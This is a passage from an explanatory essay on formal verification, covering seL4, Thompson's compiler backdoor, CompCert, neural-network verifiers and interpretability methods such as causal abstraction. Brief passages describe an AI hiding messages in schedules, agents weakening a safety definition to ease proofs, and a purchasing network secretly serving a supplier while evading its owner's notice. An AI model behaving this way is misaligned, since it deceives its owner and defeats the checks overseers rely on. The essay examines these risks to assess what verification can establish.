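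The seL4 developers faced this problem when they proved confidentiality. Their abstract specification left some choices open, and the code might have made those choices in a way that revealed a secret. They spent 18.5 person-months removing the open choices and updating the affected proofs. An AI that hid messages in its power-grid schedules, which Ammann wanted to prevent, would also be exploiting choices that a specification left open.

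A program that never orders anything also refines the budget rule. To exclude it, the designers have to specify what the program must do as well as what it may do. A definition of friendliness would need both parts. It would also have to cover how the AI chooses among permitted actions if those choices can harm people.

### The compiler in between

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had shown how an attacker could exploit such trust. The attacker changes the compiler so that it inserts a secret entrance whenever it compiles Unix's login program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling this altered compiler once, the attacker deletes the changes from its source code. Anyone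 who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the altered one will still contain both changes.

A proof about the source code would not find the secret entrance either. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, concluded that engineers need to establish trust at every level of a system. Comparing seL4's binary with its C code would expose an entrance that a compiler had added to the kernel, because the binary would do something that the C code does not. An attacker could still corrupt the comparison tool. Omohundro proposed basing everything on proof checkers short enough for people to check directly.

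Engineers can also prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler, with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert against ordinary compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. If the code from two compilers gives different answers for the same program, at least one of the compilers is wrong.

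Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown errors in the compilers they tested. Every ordinary compiler sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They also found errors in CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not cover. One arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. After Leroy's team fixed the errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no further case of wrong code in the version then under development.

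When the seL4 developers compiled their verified kernel with CompCert, the verified compiler, the kernel crashed. The instructions for the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, depended on how the previous compiler behaved. This was easy to fix, but the developers also found a mismatch between the two proofs. seL4 sometimes treats an ordinary number as a memory address in a way that the C standard leaves undefined. The kernel's proof uses a definition of C that gives this operation a meaning, while CompCert's theorem, as Klein and colleagues understood it, covers only programs that strictly follow the standard. Because the theorems used different definitions of C, both could be true without implying anything about the compiled kernel. The developers therefore chose to compare the binary directly with the program's meaning under their own definition.

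### Where errors remained

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 errors in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In more than eight months, they found no error in the verified protocols that the servers use to coordinate their copies, although mature unverified systems have many protocol errors.

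In one of these systems, the server was written as if a single call to the operating system would always deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. In another, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code used one that could lose or duplicate messages, so a client could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Two errors in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

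The study examined only three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. Still, proof seems to have removed a difficult class of errors from the parts it covered. The remaining errors were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary, where Fonseca and colleagues could concentrate their testing. Their test tools could detect 13 of the 16 errors. An AI that deals with the public would have a much larger boundary, including everyone who talks to it.

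One of the protocols, Raft, also has a formal specification that many programmers have implemented by hand without a refinement proof. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports errors in several of these implementations. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but one would expect such errors when a proof covers only the design.

### Two older objections

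In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Nobody would do this with a 20,000-line proof that a program is correct. Real programs also have enormous specifications. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers also change their programs constantly, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to believe a proof would survive a change to even one line.

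seL4 answers much of this. A program checks the proof, so people don't need to read all of it, and they can reuse most of it when the code changes. The developers kept the proof up to date for years by rechecking it automatically after each change. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, later wrote that it had made some excellent observations. But he thought it had set a reasonable kind of engineering against a view of verification that only its most naive advocates held.

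De Millo and colleagues were closer to the truth about scale. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser 2026). The part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines. At that rate, a system of 20 million lines would need more than 20,000 person-years, and the rate would probably be worse because the system's parts would interact in many more ways. Tony Hoare, who had helped invent program proofs, doubted whether most software needed them. According to Communications of the ACM, he wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer significantly from the problems his research was meant to solve.

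Fetzer's 1988 objection concerned the physical machine. In the exchange that Bishop quotes, Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gave a trivial counterexample to the claim that nobody can prove a program correct. Every program satisfies the specification "P or not P". Patrick Graydon replied that he wanted to know what software would make real chips do. A proof about an idealised chip could not establish this, so he needed other evidence, such as tests.

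Ladkin refuted a careless version of Fetzer's claim, but Graydon's version stands. On one development board, the seL4 developers often observed interrupts that their model of the hardware ruled out. The model implied that the code for handling those interrupts could never run and that a programmer could safely delete it. Engineers can correct such an error only after observing it on the chip. The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had proofs from requirements to code and from code to machine code. Bishop pointed out that even with a complete chain of proofs, engineers would still have to show that a system can withstand hardware faults.

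### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now write programs and proofs together, which changes how much work a proof takes. In *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 100 programs for graphics processors, 100 short scripts that use operating-system functions, and 20 programs for controlling a robot arm. The agents wrote them in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the system compiled the results into ordinary code.

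People wrote a small logical foundation for each field. Agents extended it with formal descriptions of the software libraries the programs would use, and people checked a random 20 per cent of these. Each description also had to accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones. The researchers then froze the descriptions so an agent could not make its proof easier by weakening the definition of safety. After that, the agents needed no human help with individual programs. If a proof failed, they repaired the proof or the code and tried again.

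The checker eventually accepted a proof for each of the 220 programs. The graphics and robot programs also passed separate safety tests, but 18 of the 100 scripts failed theirs. The proofs were valid for the formal descriptions the agents had used, but in most of the failures, which involved special access rights or operations that run at the same time, those descriptions had left out effects that matter for security.

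Mathematicians have had a similar problem with Lean, another proof checker. According to the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, Lean has accepted AI-written proofs that answered a different question from the one people had asked.

In Wu, Roberts and colleagues' study, the specification limited how useful the proofs were, at least for the scripts. The programs were mostly short, so the results don't establish that AI could verify a kernel or a large application at a similar cost. The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel took about 4 person-months to write, and the proofs specific to the kernel took 132. If AI reduced the work on proofs to a hundredth, they would take a little over one person-month, and writing the specification would take about three times as long.

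Somebody would also have to check that the specification was right. The seL4 developers did not think that reading their abstract specification was enough to show that it enforced security. They wrote shorter statements, such as the one about integrity, and proved that the specification implied them. This partly answers Loosemore's regress of specifications, because people then have to judge only the short statements. AI could reduce the work these proofs take too, but people would still have to choose the statements, and each covers only part of what they want.

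## What can be proved about trained neural networks

The developers of seL4 wrote the kernel's design before they proved that its code followed it, but nobody writes such a design for a trained neural network. Engineers could verify the short program that runs the network, but that program only multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's behavior depends on its weights. A proof therefore has to start from the weights, and anyone who wants to use what the network's parts do in the proof has to discover it first.

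A very small network illustrates how such a discovery can help. It takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x − y) and another computes ReLU(y − x), where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output is the sum of the two units. In the purchasing program, x might be an item's price and y its usual price, both scaled to between 0 and 1.

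Suppose the owner wants to know how large the output can get. The simplest method is to bound each unit separately. Since x − y is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is also at most 1, and the same goes for the other unit, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is twice the true maximum. The units are never both positive, because x can't be both larger and smaller than y, so the output never exceeds 1. Anyone who has recognised that the network computes the distance between x and y can see this immediately.

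A program can also find the better bound without recognising anything. One method replaces each unit with a straight line that is never below it. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the output is at most

(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x and y cancel, because the lines show how each unit depends on the inputs. Another method treats the cases x ≥ y and x < y separately, so only one unit matters in each. Each unit may be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which can be far too many to check separately. The best current programs combine both methods, using the straight lines to rule out most combinations at once.

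### Network verification in 2026

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that none of the inputs leads to a forbidden output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning they may answer "don't know" about a property that is true.

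Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. For example, if a network labels a particular picture as a cat, it should keep that label when each of the picture's colour values changes by up to 1/255 of its range. The proof covers all the altered pictures, but it doesn't establish that "cat" is the right label or cover a picture of a different cat.

Other properties are closer to rules of conduct. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. Under one rule, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

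Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 verifiers performed on problems of both kinds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, or about 94 per cent. The participants voted on which problems to include, so this figure doesn't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a network that somebody wanted to use. The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems. A case is refuted if the verifier found an input that breaks the rule.

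| Task | Weights per network | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Labelling images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Labelling images, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance rules, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. Nobody designed the internal parts of these networks, so Loosemore was wrong if he meant that people can never derive a guarantee about a whole system from the rules of parts that nobody designed.

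Verifiers can even prove claims about a network's effects on the world if someone supplies a world model in the right form. For the drone, researchers combined its control network with another small network they had trained to imitate how a drone moves. The verifiers had to prove stability separately for 80 ranges of states. The winner proved it for 68 and found a counterexample in each of the other 12. As with the hot-water tank, the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

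The sentence problems come closest to what a chatbot does. In some of them, the network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier takes a box of these lists, just large enough to contain several rewordings of one sentence, and tries to prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly. In most cases, the verifier disproved this instead. Some lists in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of these disproofs may not matter in practice. But a proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers.

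### The distance to frontier models

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights. The two language models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently vulnerable to emergent misalignment each had more than 200 billion, or about 1,450 times as many. Language models are also transformers, networks in which each part of the input can draw on information from the other parts. Transformers are hard to verify, so the researchers who built the image-labelling transformers in the competition gave them few layers. Those transformers had at most 76,000 weights, and the two language models were more than 2.6 million times larger.

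Proving something about everything a user might type would be much harder than proving something about small changes to one picture, even for a network of the same size. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run a language model and look at its answers. In the worst case, it has to try every text up to the chosen length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. The paper concludes that people need to restrict the inputs to a set with a formal description, such as a grammar, or find some structure that lets one argument cover many texts. A verifier that uses the weights can avoid trying every text, but only if it finds such structure.

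The verifiers are also a source of doubt. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers judged wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One of them gave 955 such answers, and its author blamed a last-minute bug for many of its invalid counterexamples. ACT, another verifier, reported proving all 200 cases for the small transformers, compared with 123 for the winner. The researchers who chose those cases had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so a false report might have gone unnoticed. SobolBox sometimes reported a property as proved after only sampling inputs, and the competition gave it credit whenever the answer appeared to be right.

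The organisers would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checked the proof of seL4. For now, a property counts as "proved" in these results if a complicated program reports that it has found a proof.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a mismatch that resembles the overflow in the purchasing program. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while a computer runs it with rounded ones. An output very close to a limit may satisfy the rule in one kind of arithmetic and break it in the other. The organisers specified which software would run the networks and accepted small discrepancies, which made the scoring consistent but did not remove the mismatch.

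Progress has nevertheless been quick. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that eight teams took part that year. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was new code that its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant. It settled almost as many cases as the winner.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, much as the seL4 developers designed their kernel with the proof in mind, but this makes the network less accurate. One such network, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, labelled 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still label 66 per cent of them correctly if colours changed by up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57 per cent correctly, and its labels were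 proved to withstand those changes for 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. If the trade-off were similar for language models, a company would have to make its model much less capable to get a guarantee about small changes.

### Compact proofs

All these verifiers look for useful structure automatically. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a human explanation of how a network works. It tests whether results from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network's weights carry out, can make proofs shorter.

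The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had about 8,300 weights and got 99.92 per cent of the possible inputs right on average. The researchers examined one network in detail and then checked that the others worked in the same way. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 13 gets about 40 times as much as 10. Inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the largest. In the sequence 12, 12, 12, 13, the 13 gets only a little over half of the attention.

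The theorems gave a lower limit on the share of inputs that a network gets right. Each proof had two parts. The first was a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second was the calculation itself, run on the weights of a particular network. The calculation was by far the longer part, so the researchers measured the length of a proof by its number of arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which relied on the explanation to different degrees.

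| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest proof needs no explanation of how the network works, because it checks all 16.8 million sequences. The proof with 34 million operations relies on the discovery that the order of the numbers hardly affects the network. It therefore checks the largest number and the last number together with at most one other, and assumes the worst about the order, which makes it about four million times shorter. But it guarantees only that there are at most 790,000 wrong answers, whereas the networks actually give about 13,000.

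The accuracy the researchers could prove fell further as they replaced more of the calculation with their explanation, because the explanation was only approximately true. The network's weights also contain small irregularities that nobody could explain. A proof has to cover the case where all of these push the output in the wrong direction at once, just as bounding the two ReLU units separately allowed for both being 1. In one version of the proof, bounding the irregularities more crudely reduced the proved accuracy from 63 per cent to 0.0003 per cent, below the 1.6 per cent expected from random guessing. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks, since the worst case gets worse with each additional part even when the real errors stay small. Heuristic arguments avoid this by assuming that such errors are unrelated, which means they are no longer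 proofs.

The researchers could prove a higher accuracy for a given length of proof when the explanation was more faithful to the network. So knowledge of a network's design helps with proofs about its low-level computation, even when people find the design only after training. However, the theorem is about the share of right answers, not about the design. Nobody disputes the specification, "output the largest number". The result is an average over all the inputs, so a bound of 95.3 per cent doesn't establish that any particular input is safe.

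Later researchers extended the approach to slightly harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to judge explanations, since a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers had obtained useful bounds for networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and on a more general family of operations. More detailed explanations gave better bounds there too. The main difficulty with larger models was that people had to write each proof by hand. The paper proposes automating part of this with crosscoders, which use one shared set of features to describe the activations in several layers of a network. It also explains one attention mechanism, but leaves for later work how to turn that explanation into a formal proof.

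*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves much narrower statements about a real language model, the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. Researchers often find that part of a model pays attention to a certain word in one example. The paper's method certifies that such a finding also holds for every small variation of that example. The tests on GPT-2 covered five examples and the first two of its 12 layers. A proof about a network's design would need theorems like these about what goes on inside it, but proving where a model's attention goes in its first two layers is still very far from proving what its goals are.

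### Turning a network into code

If people could translate a network into an ordinary program, they could discard the network and prove things about the program. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could do the translation on a large scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this on very simple networks with a fully automatic method called MIPS.

The networks were recurrent: each one reads a list step by step and keeps a short list of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory. One of them learned to add two binary numbers digit by digit. When the researchers plotted its hidden states over many examples, the points formed four tight clusters. These matched the four possible values of two bits, the digit that the network was about to output and the digit to carry. MIPS replaced each cluster with its pair of bits, listed how the bits change at each step, and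 looked for the shortest formula that produces the same list. This gave a few lines of readable Python. On other tasks, the clusters formed a grid, and MIPS translated them into whole numbers.

The researchers kept only the tasks that their networks learned perfectly, and for each one they searched for the smallest network that could do it. MIPS still produced a correct program for only 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

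Michaud and colleagues counted a program as correct if it made no mistakes in tests, which doesn't prove that it always agrees with the network. This matters less if people run the program instead of the network. Suppose a network in the purchasing program keeps track of spending, and MIPS turns it into a line of code that adds each price to a total. An engineer who runs that line in place of the network can use the earlier proof that spending never exceeds the budget, without knowing anything about the network.

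The method works only if the network has learned something that a short program can do. Adding binary numbers takes a few lines of code, but nobody knows of a short program that recognises a cat, let alone one that works out what an AI's owner would want. A translation of a large language model into code might be as long as the model and just as hard to understand.

### Causal abstraction

A less demanding aim is to keep the network and show that a simple algorithm describes how it works. Comparing inputs and outputs can't establish this, because two algorithms can compute the same answers in different ways. Causal abstraction is a formal test that also compares the effects of changing corresponding intermediate values in the network and the algorithm.

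The test requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, similar to the relation used in a refinement proof. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the part of its state that represents a variable with the value that part has on another input, and let the network finish. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. If the algorithm describes the network, the two outputs should agree for any pair of inputs.

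The two-unit network is a convenient example. One algorithm for the distance between x and y computes x − y and drops the minus sign if there is one. Another finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller from it. Both give the right distance for every input.

To test the algorithm that uses d, let d be the value of the ReLU(x − y) unit minus the value of the ReLU(y − x) unit. The units hold 0.7 and 0 for the input (0.9, 0.2). They hold 0 and 0.4 for (0.1, 0.5), so d is −0.4. Running the network on (0.9, 0.2) but replacing its hidden values with those from (0.1, 0.5) gives an output of 0.4. Replacing d with −0.4 in the algorithm also gives 0.4, so the two agree.

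The other algorithm fails. If we run it on (0.9, 0.2) but replace the larger number with the larger number from (0.1, 0.5), it outputs 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. Replacing either unit in the network, both or neither with their values from (0.1, 0.5) gives 0, 1.1, 0.4 or 0.7, but never 0.3. The network doesn't store the larger number anywhere, so this algorithm is a wrong account of how the network works, even though it always predicts the right answer.

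### When any algorithm fits

In larger networks, a single unit seldom corresponds to one variable, so researchers allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The theorem assumes that:

- there is at most a countable infinity of possible inputs, as with texts;
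- every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every possible output can result from some state of each layer;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the theorem holds because, if a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a replacement, the map can produce a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network then appears to contain the variable, although the map calculated it. The two-unit network doesn't meet the second assumption, because its hidden units keep only the difference between x and y. The inputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) produce the same hidden values, so no map can recover the larger number from them.

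The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, so they trained maps on real networks. One task was to complete a story in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. The algorithm checks which of two patterns the names follow and answers accordingly.

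With a complicated map, this algorithm matched language models of every size almost perfectly, even when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the state before dividing it into parts, came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

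Even a complicated map can fail in practice. In a separate task, one algorithm was only about 50 per cent accurate with every type of map. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their most complicated map, since the network seemed to contain the necessary information. Still, success with a complicated map is weak evidence about how a network works.

Researchers who allow any map can find variables that aren't in the network. One remedy is to allow only linear maps, and on the mango task the linear map did distinguish a trained model from a random one. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes store information nonlinearly, so linear maps may miss a variable that the network really uses. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. A limit on complexity still seems better than none, provided researchers choose it before they see the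 results and test the map on new examples.

### Whether a network has a particular goal

The claim that a network has the goal of serving its owner is about its design. It implies at least that some part of the network's state represents how good an outcome is for her, that some part represents what each order would lead to, and that the network uses both to choose an order. Causal abstraction would test this by changing those parts and checking whether the orders change as they should if the network works this way.

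Suppose a network has chosen the purchasing program's orders for a year, during which the owner used her printer every day. One algorithm buys whatever serves the owner, and another buys whatever earns the ink supplier the most money without arousing her suspicion. Both give the same orders as the network in every case that came up that year. If the network meets the theorem's assumptions, then for each algorithm there is a map that matches the network to it. A perfect match with the owner's algorithm is therefore no evidence about what the network will buy once she sells the printer.

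A simple map would provide better evidence. Using questions unrelated to shopping, researchers could look for a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes households with a printer from households without one. They could then reverse that direction while the network is choosing an order. If the network stops buying ink, this counts in favour of the owner's algorithm. If it keeps buying ink, it may be serving the supplier, or it may store whether the household has a printer in a way the researchers have missed.

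The experiments on emergent misalignment provide evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues added a single feature to GPT-4o's activations, and the model began to give harmful answers. Because the map was about as simple as possible, the result is good evidence that the feature influences the model's behavior. It doesn't establish that the model has a goal of harming people, because a model that merely imitates a certain kind of character would respond the same way.

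Researchers also measure the match between an algorithm and a network on a sample of replacements, so even a perfect score gives only a statistical guarantee for replacements chosen in the same way. A proof would have to cover every input and every replacement, in a network far larger than any in the competition. Someone would also have to write the owner's algorithm, including a formal definition of what serves her.
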